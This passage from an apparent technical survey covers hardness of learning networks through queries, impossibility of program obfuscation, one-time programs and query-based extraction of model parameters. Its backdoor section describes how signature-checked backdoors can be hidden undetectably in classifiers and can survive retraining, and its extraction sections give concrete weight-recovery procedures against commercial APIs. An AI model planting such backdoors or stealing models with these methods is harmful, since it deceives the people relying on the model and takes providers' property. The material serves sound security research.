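A client may want to generate samples rather than predict answers. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) uses the tree construction to define a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to sample from. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict this class with few mistakes.

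### When choosing the inputs does not help

Some classes of functions are much easier to learn when the client chooses the inputs. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves that no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing if it sees only random strings labeled by a finite automaton. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. With membership queries, however, L* can efficiently learn an approximation of any finite automaton, using random tests in place of a teacher.

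Angluin and Kharitonov (1995), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, showed that if RSA encryption is hard to break, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict Boolean formulas, even with membership queries. They also showed that if strong enough one-way functions exist, then either an efficient algorithm can learn formulas that are ORs of ANDs from random examples alone, or no efficient algorithm can learn them even with queries. Both results concern learners that must work for any distribution of inputs.

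The argument for ORs of ANDs uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can attach a signature to any message. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the owner can produce it. The argument starts with a function f that is hard to learn from random examples and adds a slot to its input for a signature. The new function returns f(x) if the slot holds a valid signature of x, and a fixed answer otherwise. The client's random examples come with valid signatures. The client can query any input, but it cannot sign a new x, so every query returns either the fixed answer or a value of f it already has.

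### Neural networks that resist queries

A client that queries a neural network can send any vector of real numbers, not just bit strings. Chen and colleagues prove that this wider choice of inputs need not help. Suppose that ReLU networks with L hidden layers and size polynomial in the input length d can compute a family of pseudorandom functions from d bits to one bit. Then no efficient learner with query access can learn every polynomial-size ReLU network with L + 2 hidden layers to within an average squared error of 1/16 on inputs whose d coordinates are independent standard Gaussians.

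The proof turns a pseudorandom function f_s on bit strings into a network on real vectors. Ideally, the network would replace each coordinate by 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and then apply f_s. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it cannot jump from 0 to 1 and must use a steep ramp instead, for example from 0 at zero to 1 at some small number δ. A client that queries inputs inside this ramp would feed fractions into the network for f_s, and the result might reveal something about the key. So Chen and colleagues, following a method of Daniely and Vardi, subtract a second function that is large whenever any coordinate lies on the ramp, and keep only the positive part, which makes the output zero at such points. At every real input, the client receives a number that it could have computed from the value of f_s at a single bit string. The ramp adds one hidden layer before f_s and the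 final ReLU adds one after it, which is why the theorem has L + 2.

The zeroed region can be small. If the subtracted function is positive only between −δ and 2δ, and δ is 1/(100d), about 1.2% of Gaussian inputs have a coordinate in that range. On the other inputs the network returns 0 or 1, each about half the time, so a copy that always returned ½ would have an average squared error close to ¼. Suppose a learner produced a copy with an average squared error of 1/16. Wherever rounding the copy's output gives the wrong bit, the squared error is at least ¼, so this happens on at most a quarter of inputs. The copy would then predict the pseudorandom function about 74% of the time, which Valiant's argument rules out.

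The depth at which networks become hard to learn depends on how many layers they need to compute a pseudorandom function. Circuits made of threshold gates, which return 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, can do it in four layers under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. The assumption is that, in certain groups, somebody who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ cannot tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. Two ReLU units can imitate a threshold gate, so ReLU networks become hard to learn at six hidden layers. A second assumption, learning with errors, is that it is hard to solve linear equations modulo a number when each equation contains a small random error. It implies hardness at some fixed depth that Chen and colleagues do not specify.

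Chen, Klivans and Meka gave an efficient algorithm in 2021 that learns any network with one hidden layer from queries. In 2022 the question was still open for networks with two to five hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues connected it to an old open question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be. They also proved that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random Gaussian examples alone, where Daniely and Vardi had needed three. That result assumes that a variant of learning with errors is hard, and it rules out only copies whose error is much smaller than 1/16.

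Jagielski and colleagues cite another barrier, which Das and colleagues proved for deep networks with random weights. A learner that uses only noisy averages over the data needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Jagielski and colleagues count stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, among these learners, and conclude that the barrier applies to most attempts to train a faithful copy. But Daniely and Vardi point out that stochastic gradient descent examines training points individually, so the bound does not cover it. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against training a copy than it seems.

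### Undetectable backdoors

A provider can use the same cryptography to hide behaviour inside an otherwise ordinary model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications. The firm wants to pass this check and also sell a service that gets any application approved after a few tiny changes.

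The first construction is a checksum. The firm splits the numbers in an application into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group, which specifies whether the count of non-negative numbers in that group must be odd or even. If every group meets its condition, the sign of one chosen number determines the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier returns its normal answer. An application passes the checksum by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so for n = 40 the bank, like a client looking for a point, should expect to need about 2⁴⁰ queries to find one that passes. The firm knows the bits, so it has to change at most one sign per group, plus the sign of the chosen number. However, anyone who reads the network or collects enough altered applications can work out the rule and use it too.

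Digital signatures remove this weakness. The firm splits each input into the main content w, one bit y, and a slot σ as long as a signature. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the backdoored classifier returns the label given by y; otherwise it returns the original model's answer. To activate the backdoor, the firm sets y to the label it wants, signs w and y, and puts the signature in σ. With 512-bit signatures, this changes at most 513 bits of the input. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, those could be the lowest bits of 513 of the 150,528 values, and the change would be invisible.

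The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An efficient client without the signing key cannot produce one, so it cannot find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even though every w has a version that triggers the backdoor. This is true even if the client has the whole program, because the program contains only the public key for checking signatures. But the client may notice the checking code and conclude that there is a backdoor. Seeing altered applications does not help it make new ones, since signatures on old messages do not help anyone sign new ones.

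A client that wants to copy the model cannot extract a functionally equivalent one, but only because of inputs that the client will never encounter unless the firm sends them. A copy trained on the classifier's answers would almost certainly lack the backdoor, and the client would be better off without it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor in a particular kind of network from a client that can inspect every weight. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a vector of random numbers, adds a random shift and takes a cosine with period 1, and only the output layer is trained. The firm that trains the network draws each vector so that its product with a secret vector is almost exactly a whole number plus ½. Adding the secret vector to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which flips its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. A client could tell these vectors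 from ordinary random ones only by solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. But anybody who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to get the secret vector.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. The part that checks signatures gives the same result on every input the bank can produce, so in most versions gradient descent does not change its weights. The bank can instead add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This removes the backdoor if the noise is much larger than the firm's changes to the input, but a firm that knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

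### Hard networks and trained networks

These theorems show that an efficient learner fails on some networks in a class, each with a designer who chose the weights to compute a box, a keyed function or a signature check. They do not show that a network trained on ordinary data is hard to learn. Jagielski and colleagues recovered trained networks with one hidden layer, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every test image. Their method relies on assumptions that exclude the networks in their own lower bound, and they observe that any efficient method of functionally equivalent extraction must make similar assumptions.

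Chen and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth from random examples, provided the units have no biases. For networks of a fixed size, its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but it may grow very fast with network size. This guarantee does not cover the hard networks, because they have biases and their size grows with the number of inputs.

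There is also reason to doubt that ordinary training produces pseudorandom functions by accident, because training is itself an efficient learning algorithm. By the argument above, a network trained only on the inputs and outputs of a pseudorandom function would do no better than guessing on new inputs. So whatever a network has learned to predict from examples, an efficient learner can also predict from those examples. A provider could build a pseudorandom component into its model on purpose, but random-looking answers would be useless to a client that wants a good loan classifier.

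This reasoning applies better to a client that wants task accuracy than to one that wants fidelity. A network's mistakes depend partly on its random starting weights, and the argument does not show that another learner could reproduce them. The argument also assumes that the client has examples as good as the developer's and as much computing power, which a client copying a large language model through an API usually lacks.

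## Why a running program reveals more than its answers

A provider that answers queries on its own computers can keep its program private. But some customers want the program itself, perhaps because they work offline or aren't allowed to send their data to another company. The provider would then like to rewrite the program so that it still runs but reveals nothing beyond its answers. Informal tricks, such as meaningless variable names, only slow a reader down. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) showed in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, that no rewriting method can hide everything but the answers for every program.

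### What an obfuscator has to do

An obfuscator O is an algorithm, possibly randomized, that turns a program C into another program O(C) and meets three conditions. First, O(C) must compute the same function as C. Second, O(C) may be larger and slower than C by at most a polynomial factor. Without this limit, the provider could ship a table of all the answers, which is useless for a function with 2¹²⁸ inputs. Third, O(C) must have the virtual black-box property, which means that whatever an efficient algorithm can work out from O(C), some efficient algorithm can also work out from query access to C.

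Formally, for every efficient algorithm A there must be an efficient algorithm S and a negligible function ν such that, for every program C,

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ ν(|C|).

Here A takes the obfuscated program as input and outputs one bit, such as a guess at the first bit of a secret key. S^C means that S can query C on inputs of its choice and is otherwise given only the program's size |C|. A negligible function shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial, as in the definition of pseudorandom functions.

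A may output only one bit. If it could output a long string, it could output O(C) itself. The condition would then fail immediately for any C that computes a pseudorandom function, because no efficient client with query access can write a working program for such a function. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest requirement they could, because proving that even a weak requirement cannot be met gives a stronger impossibility theorem.

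Some functions are easy to obfuscate. If a client can learn any function in a class exactly from a modest number of queries, the provider can run the same learning algorithm on its own program and ship the program it outputs. For the linear secret with w₁ = 3, w₂ = −2 and b = 5, the output is always "3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5", however the provider originally coded it. A client could have written the same program after three queries, so receiving it gives the client no advantage. A function can therefore be safer behind an API than in a shipped program only if a modest number of queries does not reveal it exactly.

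### Running one program on another

The proof begins with two programs. The provider picks two random strings α and β of k bits each and writes

C(x) = β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise;

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

C is a point function. D takes a program P as input, runs it at α and checks whether the result is β. Suppose k = 4, α = 0110 and β = 1011. Then C returns 1011 at 0110 and 0000 at the other fifteen inputs, and D returns 1 for exactly those programs that return 1011 at 0110.

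A client that holds O(C) and O(D), the obfuscated copies of C and D, can run O(D) on O(C). Each copy computes the same function as the original, so O(D) runs O(C) at α, O(C) returns β, and O(D) outputs 1. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the attack depends only on what the two programs compute and not on how they are written.

If the provider replaces C with a program Z that always returns zeros, the same procedure gives 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The client can therefore tell C from Z with near certainty.

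A client with only query access can send strings to C and programs of its own to D. Each string has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being α, and each program has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of returning β at α. The client cannot send C to D, since it has no program for C and would need α and β to write one. After q queries, the chance that it has seen a nonzero output is at most q/2ᵏ. With k = 128 and a trillion queries, that bound is about 2⁻⁸⁸.

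If O were a virtual black-box obfuscator for pairs of programs, some S would imitate A both when the client holds C and when it holds Z, with an error of at most ν each time. A's probability of outputting 1 differs by 1 − 2⁻ᵏ between the two cases, and S's differs by at most q/2ᵏ. This would require

1 − 2⁻ᵏ ≤ q/2ᵏ + 2ν.

For large k, the left side is close to 1 and the right side close to 0, so O cannot exist.

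The proof also uses the limit on slowdown. D runs whatever program it receives, and some programs never stop, so Barak and colleagues make D stop after a fixed polynomial number of steps. O(C) finishes before then because it is at most polynomially slower than C.

### Putting both into one program

The provider can combine the two programs into a single program F, with F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x). Queries to F reveal exactly what queries to C and D reveal. A client that holds O(F) can fix the first input at 0 to get a program for C, fix it at 1 to get a program for D, and run the program for D on the program for C.

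This works for programs that accept inputs of any length, but a circuit, a fixed network of logical gates, accepts inputs of only one length. The client gets its circuit for C by fixing an input of O(F), so that circuit is about as large as O(F) and too long for the D part's input.

Barak and colleagues get around this by letting the client submit C one gate at a time. They replace D with a circuit that contains a secret encryption key K and does three things. It returns an encryption of each bit of α. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation, such as AND, it returns an encryption of the result. Given k encrypted bits, it returns α if they decrypt to β, and zeros otherwise.

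The client can read the gates of the C part from the program it holds. It asks for the encrypted bits of α and works through the gates in order. If the first gate computes the AND of bits 3 and 7, the client sends those two encrypted bits with the operation AND and keeps the encrypted result. At the end it has an encryption of C(α) = β, without having seen α or β. It submits this encryption and receives α. If k = 128 and the C part has a million gates, the attack takes 1,000,129 calls, all on the client's own computer.

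A client with query access can use the same three services but does not know C's gates. It can query C on any string it can write down, though it has α only in encrypted form. It could evaluate its own circuit on the encrypted α, but it would get a useful reply only if that circuit returned β.

Pseudorandom functions make the services safe to offer. The circuit encrypts a bit b as (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), where r is a random string and ⊕ is addition modulo 2. To anyone without K, the second part looks like a random bit. A circuit cannot generate randomness, so it computes r by applying a second pseudorandom function to the query. The theorem for circuits therefore assumes that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build pseudorandom functions.

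Barak and colleagues can rule out efficient obfuscators without assuming that one-way functions exist. Suppose an efficient obfuscator exists, and apply it to a circuit that returns a secret bit b at a secret input and 0 everywhere else. The obfuscated circuit is easy to compute from the secrets, but recovering b from it must be hard, because queries would almost never reveal b. The obfuscator is therefore a one-way function. But if one-way functions exist, no obfuscator does, which contradicts the supposition.

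If the provider adds a point function that returns a full description of the other secrets at α, anyone who extracts α from a copy of the program can write out the whole original source code. Barak and colleagues show that this recovery takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the copy. It works against any copy, even one made by an obfuscator with unlimited computing time. A client with only query access cannot tell even one chosen bit of the source from a coin toss.

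### Which way the theorem points

The impossibility theorem for obfuscation is about functions that queries do not reveal. A provider can offer F through an API to any number of efficient clients and keep α, β and the source code secret, but releasing any program that computes F reveals all three. The theorem therefore gives a provider a reason to prefer the API. It does not show that a function behind an API must eventually leak.

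Some functions that are hard to learn through queries stay hidden even from someone who has the program. According to *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020), cryptographers have built obfuscators for point functions, which recognise one secret string, and for functions that compute something from the input and compare it with a secret value. A program for a point function can store a scrambled version of the string, scramble each input the same way and compare the two, much as a login system checks passwords. Someone who has the program can test guesses, as a client of an API can, but cannot read the string.

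Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". F contains a service that gives α to anyone who can evaluate another part of F on encrypted data. No ordinary classifier contains such a service, so the theorem does not rule out a provider hiding the weights of a particular trained network. But they also show that the impossibility result still holds under several natural ways of narrowing the problem.

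If factoring is hard, there are counterexamples to obfuscation even among programs as simple as constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. The same is true of ReLU networks of some fixed depth that take bit strings as input, because they can imitate such gates.

One could also accept an obfuscated program that is wrong on each input with probability at most ε. An obfuscator might then place the errors on exactly the calls the attack makes, since those calls depend on C's gates. The client can avoid this by replacing each encrypted bit with a fresh random encryption of the same bit before each call, which a special kind of pseudorandom function makes possible. A call then depends on the gates only through two bits and one of 16 logical operations. There are 64 combinations, so each call returns a wrong answer with probability at most 64ε.

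The same construction breaks some uses a provider might care about. Barak and colleagues build a signature scheme that adds two items to each signature, the value of a function like F at the message and the signing key masked by a string that only F's source code reveals. The masked key looks random to a customer who requests signatures through an API, and for that customer the scheme is as secure as the one it extends. But any program that signs messages is enough for a customer who holds it to reconstruct F, compute the mask and recover the signing key.

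Alagic and colleagues prove that the obfuscator also cannot avoid the impossibility result by turning the program into a quantum state instead of a circuit, assuming that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers.

How far the result extends to functions that people use is harder to determine. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) covers every family of pseudorandom functions, along with many encryption and signature schemes, if the client may hold extra information besides the program and if the weaker kind of obfuscation described below exists.

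The proof uses the fact that the answers of a pseudorandom function cannot be compressed. Suppose an obfuscated program O(f) is a million bits long, and consider f's yes/no answers at two million inputs. There are 2^(2,000,000) possible strings of answers but at most 2^(1,000,000) programs of that length, so almost no string has a program that short. Anyone holding O(f) has a million-bit program that reproduces f's answers. A client with query access can collect all two million answers but cannot find a program that short that reproduces them, because finding one would let it tell f from a random function.

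The extra information is a message encrypted so that anyone who knows a short program for those answers can read it, a technique called witness encryption. The holder of the program can decrypt the message, but the client with only query access cannot. This message depends on f, but Bitansky and colleagues also give a version in which the extra information is the same for every function in the family. In that version, the extra information is a program that accepts any short program, runs it at the chosen inputs and applies a secret keyed function to the answers.

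These attacks show that someone who holds a program can learn something that queries would not reveal, provided somebody has prepared the right extra information. They do not extract the key of an ordinary pseudorandom function. Bitansky and colleagues argue that extra information should be allowed because programs are seldom used alone. They also prove that allowing it is equivalent to requiring one universal S that works for every A when given A's code. Without such an S, somebody might break an obfuscated program in practice without giving any way to break the assumption behind it.

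### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their theorem does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator must still preserve the function and limit the slowdown. The definition replaces the virtual black-box property with the requirement that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function.

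F does not rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, because every program that computes F reveals the same source code, and that code doesn't help anyone tell two such programs apart. An indistinguishability obfuscator with no time limit is easy to describe. It lists all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. Finding an efficient obfuscator is difficult.

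If a provider obfuscates a neural network in this way, the definition guarantees that the client cannot learn the order of the hidden units. That guarantee is of little use because the order does not affect the answers. The definition does not directly guarantee that the client cannot learn the weights up to a reordering of those units.

Indistinguishability obfuscation does give an indirect guarantee, however, which is why cryptographers call it best possible. Let O be an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and let O′ be any other obfuscator, perhaps a better one that nobody has found yet. The provider adds idle gates to C until it is as large as O′(C). The padded C and O′(C) now have the same size and compute the same function, so O(padded C) and O(O′(C)) are indistinguishable. A client that held O′(C) could produce O(O′(C)) itself by running O, so it could have learned from O′(C)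 whatever it learns from O(padded C). If any method can hide a network's weights, O hides them too, but nobody knows whether such a method exists.

Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate indistinguishability obfuscator for all circuits in 2013. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction whose security rests on well-founded assumptions, but Cini, Lai and Woo note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (2025) that it would not be secure against quantum computers. Constructions from lattice problems might be secure against them, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current ones rely on new assumptions, many of which cryptographers have already broken.

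Indistinguishability obfuscation is still prohibitively inefficient. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, welcomed the result of Jain, Lin and Sahai but described fairly simple calculations taking multiple days of computing. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew as s^10.92 for a program of size s, and that later work reduced this to s⁵. Even at s⁵, doubling the program's size makes its obfuscated form 32 times larger.

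*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as "far from practical". It attributes much of the overhead to an encryption step that earlier schemes nest recursively for each input bit, and replaces that step with matrix multiplications. PSE, a team connected with the Ethereum Foundation, marks work on practical obfuscation as 10% complete in its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*. In the third quarter of 2026, PSE aimed to demonstrate the first obfuscation with practical performance for an input of about 64 bits, or at least to estimate the hardware it would need. By comparison, a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17,000 bits, and the program to obfuscate would be a whole language model.

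If such obfuscation became practical, it could also hide things the client would want to know. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which an attacker must make a program give a wrong answer at a randomly chosen trigger while it stays right almost everywhere else. A defender then receives the full program and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If the functions belong to an efficiently learnable class, the defender can learn a clean copy from examples and compare its answer on that input with the program's. For circuits in general, the paper shows that no efficient defender succeeds if indistinguishability obfuscation and suitable pseudorandom functions exist. By contrast, a client could at least notice the checking code in the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

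### A copy on the client's own computer

Even a perfect obfuscator would not make a shipped program as safe as an API. The virtual black-box property compares the holder of a program with an algorithm S that may send as many queries as its running time allows, but real clients of an API have to wait for answers and pay for them. That delay protects a 40-bit secret string behind an API, whereas a client running the program a billion times a second on its own hardware would find the string in about 18 minutes at most.

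| Secret function | Client of an API | Holder of an obfuscated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function of d variables | Learns it in d + 1 queries | Learns it in d + 1 runs |
| 40-bit secret string | Up to 35 years at 1,000 queries a second | Up to 18 minutes at a billion runs a second |
| 128-bit secret string | Cannot find it | Cannot find it, given a suitable obfuscator |
| The function F of Barak and colleagues | Cannot find α | Recovers the source code |

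The difference matters most for functions that a client can learn approximately from many examples. On the client's own machine, a million queries take only computing time. The provider sees none of them, so it cannot study request patterns or close accounts. It also cannot withdraw the program later or change its answers.

The provider could try to write its restrictions into the program. A good obfuscator would keep in place any rule that depends only on the current input, such as rounding numbers, returning a label without a probability, or refusing certain requests, because such a rule is part of the function. It could not enforce a rule that depends on earlier inputs, such as a limit of 1,000 answers, because the client can save a copy of the program before the first run and go back to it. The client also controls every source of randomness on its machine, so the program has to compute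 its random choices from the input when it samples, and the client can get a new draw by changing a detail of the prompt.

Marking each copy to identify which customer leaked it is not reliable either. Barak and colleagues consider marks that leave the function unchanged. If the function is learnable, the client can write an unmarked program from the answers, and for F it can reconstruct the unmarked source. An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would remove such marks from any program. The marked program and an unmarked one padded to the same size compute the same function, so a mark that could still be read after obfuscation would distinguish them, which the obfuscator is meant to prevent. Their argument does not cover marks that change a few of the answers.

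### Programs that run only once

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed one-time programs in 2008 to limit how often a customer can run a program. A one-time program works on a single input of the customer's choice and then becomes useless. Customers can copy ordinary software before running it, so the design needs special hardware called a one-time memory. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this device as holding two strings, giving out whichever one the customer asks for, and then destroying itself.

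Roughly, the provider encrypts the program so that running it requires one key for each bit of the input. For each bit, a memory device holds one key for 0 and another for 1, and the customer can get only one of them. A 17,000-bit prompt would need 17,000 of these devices for a single answer. The scheme also fails if the customer can open a device or infer its contents from, say, its power consumption.

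Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013 that quantum states cannot replace trusted hardware in stopping a customer from reusing a program, if it computes a function that always gives the same answer to the same input. The customer cannot copy the unknown quantum state that holds the program, but reading the answer does not disturb that state, because the answer was certain. The customer can then run the computation backwards to recover the program and use it again.

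One-time programs are more feasible for functions with random outputs. Gupte and colleagues construct them for all such functions, provided the customer can use part of the program only through queries. Without that condition, they construct one-time programs for a kind of pseudorandom function, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation that is secure against quantum computers. They also show that, without the condition, some functions with highly random outputs have no one-time program, even under their weakest definitions of security.

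Gupte and colleagues mention one-time tokens for language models as a possible application. A language model samples its answers, but its answers to many questions barely vary. Reading such an answer would hardly disturb the quantum state, so a customer could probably reuse the token for another question.

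## Recovering a neural network's parameters from its answers

A client can sometimes calculate a model's parameters from its answers alone. The simplest case is logistic regression, a common model for yes/no predictions. It computes w·x + b from d inputs and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))). The client can recover w·x + b as ln(p/(1 − p)), then solve for w and b with d + 1 queries, as for any linear function.

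Suppose a service computes a linear function with weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2 and bias b = 5, then uses the logistic function to return the result as a probability. At (0, 0) the probability is 0.9933, so the client can recover b by computing ln(0.9933/0.0067) = 5.00. Two more queries give w₁ and w₂. The method needs fairly precise probabilities. If the service rounded 0.9933 to 0.99, the client would get 4.6 for b instead of 5.

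Tramèr and colleagues recovered the parameters of logistic regressions for six data sets. They needed 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested.

### Attacks on two commercial services

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, two services that hosted customers' models and answered queries to them. Every copy matched its original on all the inputs they tested.

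| Service and model | Data set | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Circles | 278 | 28 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris | 644 | 68 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

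The Digits model sorts 64-pixel images into ten classes. It has 65 coefficients per class, or 650 in total, and the attack used one query per coefficient. The other Amazon models took more work because Amazon, by default, divided each numerical input into ranges and gave each range its own coefficient. The client first had to find the edges of the ranges by searching for values at which the answer changed. Even so, the most expensive attack on Amazon cost 15 cents.

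Equation solving does not work for decision trees, because a tree's confidence value is not a formula in the input features. But the client can use the value to identify which leaf an input has reached. By changing one feature at a time, the client finds the thresholds at which the leaf changes and reconstructs the path to each leaf.

This goes wrong when different leaves give the same answer. The Steak Survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and the first version of the attack produced a copy that matched it on 92% of test inputs. BigML also accepted inputs with missing values and answered them from the point in the tree where it needed the missing value. This let the client explore the tree from the top down and copy it perfectly.

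The equations for a neural network with a hidden layer cannot be solved directly, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy to reproduce the original network's probabilities. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. But this kind of training can produce a different function that also fits the answers.

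Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, also store some of their training examples and compare each new input with them. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted such a model built on 20 images of handwritten digits, the parameters they recovered included recognisable versions of those images.

### Why a ReLU network gives its weights away

A client can do better than training a copy on the answers when the hidden units are ReLUs. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of the input, and the client can measure its slope with nearby queries. The slope changes abruptly at a critical point, an input where the weighted sum inside one unit is zero. The size of the change depends on that unit's weights.

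Suppose the provider's network has one hidden unit and returns

f(x) = 4·max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1) + 7.

The client knows this form but not the numbers. It keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. Near x₁ = 0 the output stays at 7. At x₁ = 2 the output is 19, and it rises by 8 for each unit of x₁. These two lines, extended, meet at x₁ = 0.5 and an output of 7. A query at (0.5, 0) returns 7, so this is almost certainly the critical point. Carlini and colleagues use this shortcut because it takes only a few queries, whereas repeated halving needs another query for each binary digit of precision.

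The client then takes small steps of 0.01 forwards and backwards from the critical point, adds the two outputs, and subtracts twice the output at the point itself. For a linear function the result would be zero, so whatever remains comes from the unit that switches:

- along x₁: 7.08 + 7 − 14 = 0.08
- along x₂: 7 + 7.12 − 14 = 0.12
- along both at once: 7 + 7.04 − 14 = 0.04

The results for x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the unit's weights are too, apart from their signs. Stepping along both inputs at once gives the difference between the two results. Weights with the same sign would give 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, so the signs are opposite. The sum inside the unit is zero at (0.5, 0), so if the weights are 2 and −3, the bias is −1. The client now knows that this sum is c(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1) for some number c.

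Other hidden units do not affect this measurement if none of them switches within the small steps, because their contributions are linear there and cancel out. The client can therefore search along random lines through the input space for critical points and measure the corresponding unit at each one.

The size of c does not matter, because rescaling a unit and adjusting its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. The sign of c does matter. If c is negative, the unit is on where the client thinks it is off. In the example the client can see that the output is flat on the left of the critical point, so the unit must be off there. But if other units added −8x₁ near that point, the output would fall on the left and be flat on the right, although the unit would still be off on the left. The kink itself does not reveal the sign, because for any u

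4·max(0, u) = 4·max(0, −u) + 4u.

Flipping the unit changes the function only by the linear term 4u, which the other units might be supplying.

The client can determine the sign of each unit if the layer has no more units than the network has inputs. For each unit, it solves linear equations to find an input change that alters that unit's sum and no other's. If its guess about the sign is right, lowering the sum from zero leaves the network's output unchanged. If raising the sum does so instead, the client flips the sign. It can then compute the hidden units' outputs for any input. The final layer is a linear function of those outputs, so the client can find its parameters by solving linear equations.

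### Peeling off the layers

A random search in a deeper network finds critical points of units in every layer but does not show which layer each point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate weights from every point as if it came from the first layer. Points from the same first-layer unit give the same weights up to a scaling factor, so the client keeps the vectors that recur. Points from deeper units give vectors that do not match one another, because the route from the input to a deeper unit depends on which earlier units are on.

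Once the client knows the first layer, it can compute that layer's outputs and treat them as the inputs to a network with one layer fewer. It cannot set these inputs freely, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. On average, about half the units also output zero at any given point, which hides the weights attached to them. The client takes small steps in random directions, solves for the weights that aren't hidden, and combines results from several critical points of the same unit. If one point gives the weights (2, 4, unknown) and another gives (unknown, 2, 3), doubling the second set makes the shared entry match, and combining the two gives (2, 4, 6). If two results share several entries and no single factor makes them all match, the results come from different units.

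Small errors in the recovered weights grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to make recovery of the third fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore correct each layer before moving on. They use the recovered weights to predict where a unit's critical points should be, search nearby for the real ones, and solve for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

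The signs are the hardest part when a layer has more units than the network has inputs, as is usual in practice, because the client can then no longer change one unit's sum without changing others. Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. For each, they compute what the layer would output at critical points that all belong to one unit in the next layer. With the right signs, a single weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant is zero at every point, which almost certainly isn't the case with wrong signs. This takes few queries, but a layer of n units has 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and far more than any computer can try for 256.

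The largest network recovered in "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recognised handwritten digits and had 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took under an hour and 2^21.5 queries, or roughly three million, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 2⁻²⁵. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues used 2^20.2 queries, or roughly 1.2 million, on a network of the same size and had a worst-case error of about 34.

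That network has a single hidden layer with fewer units than inputs, so its signs were easy to find. The largest network with more than one hidden layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered had hidden layers of 40 and 20 units and about 4,000 parameters. They say that a provider could easily break the attack by adding noise or returning only labels.

### Recovering the signs faster

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine the signs one unit at a time. From a critical point of the unit, the client takes a small step in the direction that changes the unit's sum the most, and another in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change on towards the output only on the side where it is on, so the side with the larger change in output is probably that side. Other units also respond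 to the steps and can hide this unit's effect, so the client repeats the comparison at 200 critical points and takes the majority result.

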